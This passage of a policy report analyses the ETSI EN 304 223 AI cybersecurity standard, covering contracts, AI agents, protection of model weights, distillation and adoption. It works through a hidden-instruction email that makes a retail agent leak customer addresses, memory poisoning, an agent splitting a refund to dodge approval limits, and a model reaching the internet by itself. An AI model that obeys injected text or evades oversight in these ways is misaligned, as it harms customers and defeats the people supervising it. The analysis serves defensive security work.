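A contract that merely requires conformity to EN 304 223 leaves the recommendations optional. The retailer could get more protection by naming the ones it needs and making them obligations:

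| Recommendation | What the retailer could put in its contract |
|---|---|
| Share security test findings (5.2.5-3) | The model company sends a test report for each new version |
| Help customers evaluate changes (5.4.1-3) | The retailer can test a new version for 30 days before the switch |
| Repeat security tests after major updates (5.4.1-2) | The model company tests every new version before release |

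If the model company then failed to send a report, it would breach the contract, even though no law required the report. A small retailer may not have enough bargaining power to get such terms, but a large customer or a group of customers might.

Public authorities can also refer to standards when they buy technology. In 2012, the Commission drew up guidelines on using them in tender documents, according to *Indispensable baseline security requirements for the procurement of secure ICT products* (2016), a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. EN status helps here because the EU's 2014 procurement directive lists national standards that adopt European Standards among the references a public buyer can use in its technical specifications. The buyer has to accept equivalent solutions, so a supplier that met the same security needs in another way could still compete. A city buying a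 chatbot for residents could ask for conformity to EN 304 223 "or equivalent" and specify what evidence it would accept.

The standard's role in insurance and in negligence claims is more speculative. An insurer could ask applicants whether they follow it, and a customer harmed by an attack could cite it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. But there is no documented case of either, and courts and insurers would also have to interpret its vague wording.

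## How well does it cover AI agents and the most capable models?

EN 304 223 applies to AI agents and the most capable models but has no provisions specific to either. Its general rules put useful limits on what an agent can access, but they cover the agent's identity, memory and individual actions much less well. Developers have to protect confidential models from theft, but the standard doesn't specify how capable an attacker the protections should be able to stop.

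### Attacks on AI and harm from AI

The standard aims to protect AI systems from attackers, and it protects people from AI systems only indirectly. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot to write a phishing email and it complies. The criminal has misused the chatbot without attacking it, so the case falls outside the standard. If the chatbot normally refuses and the criminal gets around the refusal with a specially worded prompt, that is an adversarial attack under ETSI's definition and provision 5.1.2-2 applies, even though the victims receive the same email.

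This boundary comes from the UK government. A footnote in DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) excludes AI safety and "the cyber security risks that stem from AI". ETSI's implementation guide also puts misuse out of scope, though it lists seven controls that could reduce it, including human oversight, rate limits and logging. Some of the guide's examples still involve misuse. In one, a company learns from the authorities that someone has been spreading misinformation through its chatbot for six months.

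The most capable models, often called frontier AI, are in scope. DSIT explicitly included them because all types of AI need security. It also asked whether AI faced further cybersecurity risks, such as those linked to frontier models, and 46% of the 99 respondents said yes. DSIT replied that its risk assessment already covered many of their suggestions and quite a few others were out of scope. The government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) was responsible for research on cyber misuse and on systems that might "act autonomously and evade human oversight".

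The standard therefore largely leaves out a model's own conduct too. If a model in development got onto the internet without an attacker's help, no provision would directly address the problem. Some could limit the damage, such as the requirement to separate development environments from other systems (5.2.2-3). But a company that considered only who might attack its model could easily overlook the possibility of the model getting onto the internet by itself.

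### Why agents are exposed

According to Nannini and colleagues, an AI agent breaks a goal into steps, uses outside tools, carries out steps without approval for each one, changes things in the outside world and adjusts its plan based on the results. They consider tool use the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. Their examples include agents that process refunds, rank job applicants, trigger payments and deploy software.

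Suppose the outdoor clothing retailer replaces its chatbot with an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends replies. An attacker sends an email asking about a delivery, with a hidden instruction to include the addresses of the last 50 customers in the reply. The agent may follow the instruction, because it can't reliably tell the retailer's instructions from a stranger's. Every step uses an ability that the retailer deliberately gave the agent, so the attacker doesn't need to break into anything.

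The attack depends on three conditions: the agent reads text from strangers, has access to private data and can send information out. Removing any one of them would stop it, but at very different costs:

| Change | Why the attack fails | Cost to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads no outside text | The attacker can't give it instructions | It can't answer emails |
| The agent sees only the sender's own orders | It has no other addresses to reveal | Small, because it rarely needs other orders |
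| An employee approves every reply | The employee can stop the message | Slower replies and more staff time |

The second change is clearly the best, provided the retailer checks who sent the email, since attackers can forge a sender's address.

### Limiting what an agent can do

The provisions never mention agents, but the definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them. The most useful provision for agents is 5.1.2-6, which allows a system only the permissions it needs on other systems and requires a risk assessment of those permissions. In the guide, ETSI cites the "huge potential and interest" in agentic systems as background to this requirement. A customer service agent with access to every customer's orders would probably breach it, because answering one customer doesn't require the others' data.

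The provision offers less protection when an agent needs the dangerous permission to do its job. The email agent needs to issue refunds, so an attacker who convinces it that a pair of boots arrived damaged can get money through a permission that conforms to the standard. The retailer could have its payment system cap the agent's refunds at €50 per order and €500 a day, which would limit losses from this kind of fraud to €500 a day. A good risk assessment should lead to a cap like this, but the provision doesn't mention limits on amounts, frequency or duration.

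The company also decides what the agent is for, so it can justify more permissions by giving the agent a broader task. An agent that answers questions about deliveries needs very few permissions, while one that "runs customer service" could need almost all of them.

ETSI recommends that the risk assessment cover "all possible model states", including connections used in the wrong order. For agents, this quickly becomes impossible to do by hand. Over five steps, an agent with three tools can use them in 3⁵ = 243 sequences, and an agent with 20 tools can use them in 20⁵ = 3.2 million.

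Blocking dangerous combinations is more practical. For example, once the agent has read an email from outside the company, the retailer's software could prevent it from contacting anyone except the sender. As with the chatbot's permissions, the software has to enforce this rule independently of the model. Nannini and colleagues list enforcing privilege limits outside the model as a cybersecurity challenge specific to agents. EN 304 223 doesn't specify where a company should enforce these limits.

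### Approving individual actions

No provision requires a person to approve an agent's actions, however serious the consequences. A company could let an agent pay all its invoices unsupervised and still conform to the standard, because provision 5.1.4-3 applies only to companies that rely on human oversight as a control.

A duty to approve every action would be unworkable. If the retailer's agent handles 500 emails a day and takes four actions for each, an employee has 2,000 actions to review. At 30 seconds each, this takes almost 17 hours, or the full working day of two people. If the retailer requires approval only for refunds above €50 and messages with attachments, and these make up 3% of the actions, the reviews take half an hour. The standard could have required companies to decide for themselves which actions need approval and to record their reasons.

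Nannini and colleagues also warn that agents trained with reinforcement learning may evade oversight. This training rewards good results, so an agent may learn to avoid anything that gets in the way of them. For instance, it might split a €90 refund into two of €45 because smaller refunds go through without approval. The retailer could prevent this by applying the approval limit to the total refunded per order. Provision 5.1.4-3 is broad enough to cover evasion, but the examples in ETSI's guide are about overburdened reviewers and poor approval screens, so a company that followed only those examples might not test for it.

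### Logs, identity and memory

System Operators have to log "system and user actions" (5.4.2-1), which clearly include an agent's actions. An entry such as "14:02, refund of €48, order 7731" would probably satisfy the requirement. But to find out why the agent issued the refund, the retailer would also need to know which email it was handling and what else it had read.

The retailer also needs to know who acted. If the agent uses an employee's account, its refunds appear under her name, and the retailer can't block the agent without locking her out. A separate account for each agent solves both problems, but the standard doesn't explicitly require one. The closest provision, 5.2.1-2, requires organisations to have processes and tools to track and authenticate their assets, and a strict assessor might argue that an agent is an asset.

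Agents that save notes from one task to use in later ones have another weakness. If an attacker gets the email agent to note that a certain customer is always entitled to a refund, the agent may act on the note weeks later, when nothing in the current email looks suspicious. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA has identified poisoning through memory as a threat to autonomous agents, along with identity spoofing and privilege escalation (gaining more permissions than intended).

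Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires checks on data and inputs "when designing the model" and again when someone revises it. Saving a note is neither designing nor revising the model, so the provision doesn't clearly cover it. The retailer would have to rely on the general duty to withstand adversarial attacks.

Agents can also pass tasks to one another. Suppose the email agent can't cancel orders but can send requests to a warehouse agent that can. An attacker who manipulates the email agent may be able to cancel orders through the warehouse agent. Provision 5.1.2-6 requires the retailer to assess the connection between them, but doesn't specify whether the warehouse agent should act with its own permissions or only with the email agent's. Using only the email agent's permissions is safer, because the attacker then can't cancel orders through the warehouse agent.

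### An inventory of actions

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a company offering an agent should begin by listing all its external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Their aim is compliance with EU law, but the list is just as useful for security. For the retailer's agent, it might begin like this:

| Action | Data | Connected system | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
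| Look up an order | Name, address and items | Order database | Customer |
| Issue a refund | Order value and payment reference | Payment service | Customer |
| Send a reply | Anything the agent has read | Email server | Recipient and anyone the reply mentions |

The danger is clearest in the last row, because a reply can contain anything the agent has read. EN 304 223 already requires an inventory of assets and their connections (5.2.1-1). This inventory would include the three connected systems, but not necessarily what the agent can do with them or who could be harmed.

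As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, according to Nannini and colleagues. They add that OWASP's list of the ten main risks to agentic applications came too late for the working draft of prEN 18282, the cybersecurity standard for the AI Act. The draft does flag the risk of agents that can run any code they write. In EN 304 223, that risk falls under the general rules on permissions and threat analysis.

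### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers, where the developer's filters, query limits and account bans no longer apply. The thief can also train the model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer can't undo the theft by changing a password or releasing an update.

Provision 5.2.1-4.2 covers this risk in one sentence, which requires Developers to give "proportionate protections" to any weights and training data that might be confidential. DSIT added it after the consultation.

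ETSI doesn't explain what the protections should be proportionate to. A company might consider only what it would lose if a competitor obtained the model. But if the model is very good at finding flaws in other people's software, most of the harm from a theft could fall on the public. A company that ignored this harm could choose much weaker protections and still call them proportionate.

The provision also leaves open which attackers a company should be able to stop. The necessary protections vary greatly:

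| Attacker | Possible method | Useful protections |
|---|---|---|
| Curious employee | Copies a file from a shared folder | Access for only a few people, and alerts |
| Criminal group | Steals an administrator's password | A second login step, and limits on outgoing data |
| Foreign intelligence service | Recruits an insider or tampers with hardware | Isolated networks, hardware checks and two-person approval |

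A shop that trained a small recommendation model could reasonably stop at the first row. A leading AI company would need all three, but the standard gives an assessor no clear basis for requiring the third.

The guide adds little to this provision, only referring to ETSI's general advice on sensitive data, which includes encryption, multi-factor authentication, restricted access and alerts for unusual activity. Even with the isolated storage ETSI suggests for large providers, these measures aren't a plan for stopping an attack by a government.

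The largest models are so big that limiting how fast data can leave the storage area would slow a theft and give security staff much more time to notice it. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need more than 18 days if the company limited outgoing data to 10 megabits per second. The standard doesn't require such a limit.

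The standard refers to two documents about advanced AI. It lists the G7's 2023 code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI under five of its principles, and a 2023 beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* under Principle 2. Both are informative references, so neither makes the requirements stricter for companies with the most capable models.

### Copying a model through its answers

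Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also do it without permission and gain some of the stronger model's abilities without seeing its weights.

This kind of copying doesn't fit ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack, because the questions can be ordinary and the answers correct. But provision 5.2.2-2 requires controls against attacks through an API and mentions reverse engineering. ETSI's guide also defines model extraction broadly enough to include approximating a model by querying it. A Developer that sells access to a powerful model should therefore treat unauthorised distillation as an attack it has to mitigate.

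Query limits and monitoring of single accounts work poorly against someone who tries to copy a model by spreading varied questions over thousands of accounts, as in the campaigns Anthropic reported. The provider therefore has to compare accounts, for example by looking for shared payment details, network addresses or question patterns.

Even good controls can't solve the problem completely, because a copier can use the same answers that paying customers want. ETSI's advice on other provisions can make the problem worse. It suggests that large providers show confidence scores and summaries of the model's reasoning to help people assess its outputs, but a copier could train on these as well. The provider has to decide how much explanation customers need, and the standard has no guidance on weighing that need against the risk of copying.

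### Stronger rules for the computers that run AI

ETSI has since published a more detailed specification for the computers and software that AI runs on. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), or TS 104 033, appeared in May 2026. It is for designers of platforms in data centres and in edge computing, where processing takes place close to the source of the data. Many of its rules are much more concrete than those of EN 304 223:

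| Subject | Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Disable external hardware interfaces after manufacture; prohibit remote access to accounts with full control of the system | None |
| Start-up | Secure boot, which checks that the start-up software is genuine | None |
| Models in storage and transit | Keep them confidential | Allow decryption only on designated hardware; check that nobody has altered them |
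| Shared processors | Keep each customer's resources separate | Separate them in hardware instead of software |
| Signs of attack | Record events involving AI assets | Detect abnormal network traffic and attempts to infer sensitive data |

These rules could make weights considerably harder to steal. If only designated processors can decrypt a model, a thief who copies the encrypted file can't run it elsewhere. But this protection is only a recommendation, and it wouldn't stop an insider who could export the model after decryption.

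ETSI also recommends that platforms be able to isolate prompts, data and reasoning from one another to prevent injection attacks. For the retailer's agent, this could keep one customer's data out of another's conversation. Isolation is unlikely to stop prompt injection completely, because the agent has to consider the customer's email and the retailer's instructions together to reply.

Under TS 104 033, a platform "should" support the requirements of EN 304 223, and an annex maps one document to the other. But EN 304 223 is older and has no binding references, so an AI company can conform to it while using a platform that doesn't meet TS 104 033.

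### The report on generative AI

ETSI announced TR 104 159 as an application of the standard's principles to generative AI and published it in January 2026 as *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI*. It covers much of what the standard leaves out, including deepfakes, disinformation, spam, malicious code and copyright infringement. Its countermeasures include detecting, reporting and removing harmful content.

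The report overlaps with EN 304 223 on direct and indirect prompt injection and on loss of confidentiality. But it isn't structured around the standard's 13 principles, and its concluding table relates generative AI to "trustworthy AI" rather than to those principles. It is more useful to a platform that has to deal with fake videos than to a company that wants to secure an agent or protect its model weights.

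### Is a baseline enough?

The best defence of EN 304 223 is that ETSI designed it as a minimum for everyone. A small shop and a leading AI laboratory can both keep an inventory, test their systems and plan for incidents. If the standard required every Developer to defend its model weights against foreign intelligence services, most Developers would ignore it. DSIT planned its codes of practice the same way, with basic advice for all organisations and more specific advice where the risks are greater.

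General wording also stays useful for longer. For example, a rule about permissions still makes sense when a chatbot becomes an agent. Nannini and colleagues note that the AI Act doesn't define agents either, and consider this a deliberate choice that avoids constant updates as the technology changes.

This defence is convincing for model weights. Only a few companies have models that a foreign government would put great effort into stealing, and a separate, stricter standard could apply to them. The defence is weaker for agents, because ordinary businesses use them and often give them access to customer data and payments. Separate accounts, spending limits and a list of actions that need approval would be cheap even for a small retailer, and ETSI could have included them in the baseline without tying it to a particular technology.

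## Is it the first global standard, and who uses it?

EN 304 223 is probably the first European Standard on AI cybersecurity, but it is "global" only in the sense that anyone may use it. At least two national standards bodies adopted it within weeks, and Ireland's cybersecurity centre has based advice for public bodies on it. There is little evidence that companies use it.

### Two different claims

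In a January 2026 press release, ETSI called the document "a first globally applicable European Standard (EN) for AI cybersecurity". Four months later, in its magazine, it called the document "the first global standard that sets minimum security requirements" for the whole AI life cycle and everyone in the supply chain.

The press release claims only that the document is the first among European Standards. That is probably correct, because the closest alternative, prEN 18282, is still a draft. The words "globally applicable" add little to the claim, because most published standards can be used anywhere. A retailer in Brazil, for example, can download this one and follow all 72 provisions whether or not any Brazilian authority has agreed to them.

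The magazine's claim is much broader, because it drops the word "European" and so compares the document with everything published anywhere. It could also suggest that countries around the world have agreed on the text. Companies from outside Europe can join ETSI and help with drafting, but only the national bodies of European countries vote on an EN. ETSI wrote in the press release that this vote gave the standard "a broader international scope", although the vote only added European approval to a text that anyone could already use. The magazine article invites worldwide adoption but doesn't name a country outside Europe that has adopted the standard.

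ETSI can fairly argue that a European standard may become global if it is widely used outside Europe. GSM began as a European mobile phone system and spread to most of the world. Singapore uses ETSI's standard for consumer devices in its security labels. EN 304 223 could spread in the same way, but it is only a year old.

The magazine also cites feedback from "hundreds of organisations" and from government departments in more than 20 countries. That feedback was on the UK Code and the 2023 guidelines, not on the EN, and commenting on a draft does not mean adopting the final version. Only about 84 organisations answered the UK consultation, so most of the "hundreds" must have commented in some other way.

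The word "first" is also a problem, because the EN can't be the first global standard if ETSI's earlier Technical Specification, which has the same provisions, already was one. The UK government called the specification a global standard, and in December DSIT (2025) used the term "global ETSI standard" for the EN.

### How it compares with similar documents

Several other organisations have published or drafted documents on securing AI:

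| Document | Date and status | What EN 304 223 has that it lacks | What it has that EN 304 223 lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's guidelines on securing AI systems | 15 October 2024, published as advice | Binding "shall" requirements; a vote by national standards bodies | Case studies, including one on risk assessment |
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | First version July 2025, guidelines for version 1.1 June 2026 | A vote by national standards bodies; requirements that fit on six pages | Independent audits at least once a year |
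| NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI | 16 December 2025, initial public draft | Fixed requirements for named roles | Advice on using AI for defence and on resisting attackers who use AI |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Still a draft when ETSI adopted the EN | Binding "shall" requirements | Drafting and voting by national bodies from around the world |

Singapore's guidelines are a serious challenge to the claim that the EN is the first global standard. They cover an AI system's whole life, and Singapore published them almost 14 months before ETSI adopted the EN. But they are advice, so a company can't conform or fail to conform to them. ETSI's guide also contains case studies, so a company that uses it with the EN loses little compared with one that uses Singapore's guidelines.

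The 2023 guidelines from the NCSC, CISA and their partners are even older and also cover the whole life cycle. Agencies from 18 countries backed them, so they are arguably more global than the EN, but they too contain only advice.

The NIST draft appeared eight days after ETSI adopted the EN. It applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI, and organisations use it to decide which security outcomes matter most to them. That makes it more flexible than the EN but gives a customer even less to check. It is also broader than the EN, covering both attacks on a company's own AI systems and criminals' use of AI to attack the company.

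ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance on security threats to AI systems. ISO and IEC have national members on every inhabited continent, so their standards are global in a stronger sense than ETSI's. They had already published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, which sets requirements for how organisations govern AI in general, with security as only one part.

The AI Controls Matrix is the closest of these documents to the EN, because it is also a list of measures that an assessor can check. It comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and has 18 domains. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explain how companies that develop and distribute models should apply it. Under the matrix, a model company has to commission an independent assessment at least once a year. The guidelines add that it should do so again after significant changes, and that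 the assessors should be independent of the teams that build and run the system. The guidelines also call for follow-up checks on whether the company has fixed the problems.

EN 304 223 makes both independent testing and retesting after a major update optional. A model company's yearly outside assessment could therefore be more useful to the outdoor clothing retailer than the company's own declaration that it conforms to the standard, though the retailer would still need to see the assessment report.

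The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines recommend ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 for these yearly assessments, but not EN 304 223. The Alliance published them six months after ETSI adopted the EN, so ETSI's standard was not yet a default choice for AI auditors.

ETSI's claim in the magazine holds only with all its qualifications. The document has to be a standard that sets minimum security requirements for the whole life cycle and for everyone in the supply chain. Of the documents discussed here, only the UK Code and ETSI's own specification met nearly all of those conditions earlier, and they contain the same provisions.

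ETSI says it has mapped the EN to the NIST profile and Singapore's guidelines. A mapping lists which parts of one document correspond to which parts of another. A company in Singapore that already follows the local guidelines could use the mapping to see what the EN would add. But it doesn't commit NIST or Singapore to accepting the EN in place of their own documents.

### Adoption by national standards bodies

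Estonia's edition became valid 23 days after ETSI adopted the standard. Slovenia's standards body began its work on 15 December 2025 and finished on 7 January 2026, six weeks before its own due date. Both countries were far ahead of ETSI's deadline of 30 September 2026.

National standards bodies could adopt the standard quickly because doing so took little work. The Slovenian edition is ETSI's 16-page English text, and its catalogue entry adds a title and summary in Slovenian. Estonia's standards body doesn't sell the document and sends readers to ETSI's free download.

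Two of more than 30 countries adopted the standard early, which is too few to show how many of the others met the deadline. A delay would hardly affect companies, because they can use ETSI's copy even if their own country hasn't published one.

National adoption is also poor evidence of demand, because Slovenia and Estonia had to adopt the standard whether or not any company there wanted it.

### Ireland's guidelines for public bodies

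The strongest documented use of the standard is in Ireland, where the National Cyber Security Centre has written guidelines for public bodies that build, buy or run AI systems. The guidelines, *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, draw on international standards, "principally ETSI EN 304 223". They condense ETSI's 13 principles into seven, across the same five phases, and turn the provisions into questions that a small IT team can work through. The guidelines also apply them to two scenarios, an AI assistant for office work and a public chatbot for citizens' questions.

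Some of the questions go further than the standard:

| Subject | EN 304 223 | Irish guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a test | No pass mark, and no duty to set one | Has the organisation set its criteria before testing, and has someone formally signed off the results? |
| Prompt injection | Not named in any provision | Does the test plan cover it? |
| Recovery after an attack | Restoring a known good state is only recommended | Do the recovery plans make this possible? |
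| Suppliers' use of data | Users have to be told how the system uses their data | Do contracts set enforceable limits on using the data for training? |

However, NCSC-IE states that the guidelines are not regulatory direction, and it refers organisations to ETSI's own documents for formal conformity. An Irish department could follow the guidelines without conforming to EN 304 223, or ignore both. The guidelines show that a government agency found the standard useful as a source, but not that any public body follows it.

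NCSC-IE recommends applying the principles within CyFun, a general cybersecurity framework, rather than on their own. It has mapped all 72 provisions to CyFun and concluded that such frameworks may need extra controls for AI. In 2024, techUK's members similarly asked the British government to add AI controls to existing standards. The EN could realistically spread this way, since an organisation that already has a security programme can adopt the AI-specific parts and skip the rest.

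The Irish guidelines give the standard's number correctly in some places but call it "EN 104 223" in an appendix, and their links lead to the older Technical Specification. A reader who followed a link could wrongly conclude that the specification's binding references also apply to the EN.

### The UK's promised update

When the British government published its Code in January 2025, it promised to update the Code and its guide to match ETSI's documents once they existed (DSIT, 2025). In January 2026, techUK reported that the update would come soon.

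The update to the Code apparently hasn't come. On 19 May 2026, DSIT's page for the Code showed no changes since publication. The department's newsletters from March (DSIT, 2026) and May (DSIT, 2026) don't mention an update, and neither does the list of contents in DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) from September. A reorganisation in July may be the reason, as the government's cyber security team moved from DSIT to a new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, but there is no evidence that the move delayed the Code.

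The delay has little practical effect, because the Code's provisions are already almost identical to ETSI's. The main inconvenience is that the two documents number their provisions differently, so a British company that has organised its records by the Code's numbers has to convert those numbers for a customer who asks about the EN.

The government has also shifted its attention towards other risks. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's statement to Parliament on 12 October, covers the testing of advanced models, plans for incidents caused by AI agents, and the use of AI to find flaws in the government's own software. Two pilot programmes had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments. The statement doesn't mention the Code or the ETSI standard.

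Narayan said that the British government was considering how a bill on cybersecurity for essential services could better protect against AI risks, and that a National Cyber Action Plan was still to come. Either could refer to EN 304 223, but the minister gave no sign that it would.

### Use by companies and buyers

Apparently no AI company has publicly claimed to conform to EN 304 223, and no government, regulator or public buyer has announced that it requires conformity. ETSI's magazine article names no users either. The hospital, law firm and software company it mentions are hypothetical cases from the implementation guide.

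Some organisations may be using the standard without saying so publicly. Hall hoped that organisations would refer to it in their internal policies, supplier requirements, procurement and audits, but most of these documents are private. If a bank had copied the provisions into its contracts with AI suppliers, outsiders would probably never find out. Public tenders are the main exception. If a public buyer asked for conformity in a tender notice, that would be good evidence of demand.

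Companies also have little reason to advertise conformity yet, because it gives them no legal advantage under the AI Act and no certificate with an agreed meaning.

It will be hard to tell whether use of EN 304 223 is growing, because nobody publishes a count comparable to the one for Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme. That scheme certifies that an organisation has basic protection against common attacks, and the government publishes the number of certificates every quarter. Organisations received 61,430 in the year to 30 June 2026, according to the September newsletter. EN 304 223 could hardly have matched that figure in its first year, because Cyber Essentials is much older.

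The British government has also promoted Cyber Essentials much harder. In October 2025, it wrote to the companies in the FTSE 100 and FTSE 250 share indexes asking them to take three steps, including requiring Cyber Essentials from their suppliers. More than 140 businesses have since signed a public pledge to take those steps, which don't include adopting the AI Code or EN 304 223.

In a government survey published on 30 April 2026, DSIT reported that 31% of British businesses were adopting or exploring AI, and that 76% of those had no cybersecurity practices to manage the risks. So at most about 7% of all businesses were adopting or exploring AI and had such practices. Those businesses could have been following the UK Code, the ETSI standard, another framework or their own rules, so the number following EN 304 223 was probably far smaller. The survey came out less than five months after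 ETSI adopted the EN, so it is a better measure of the starting point than of the standard's success.
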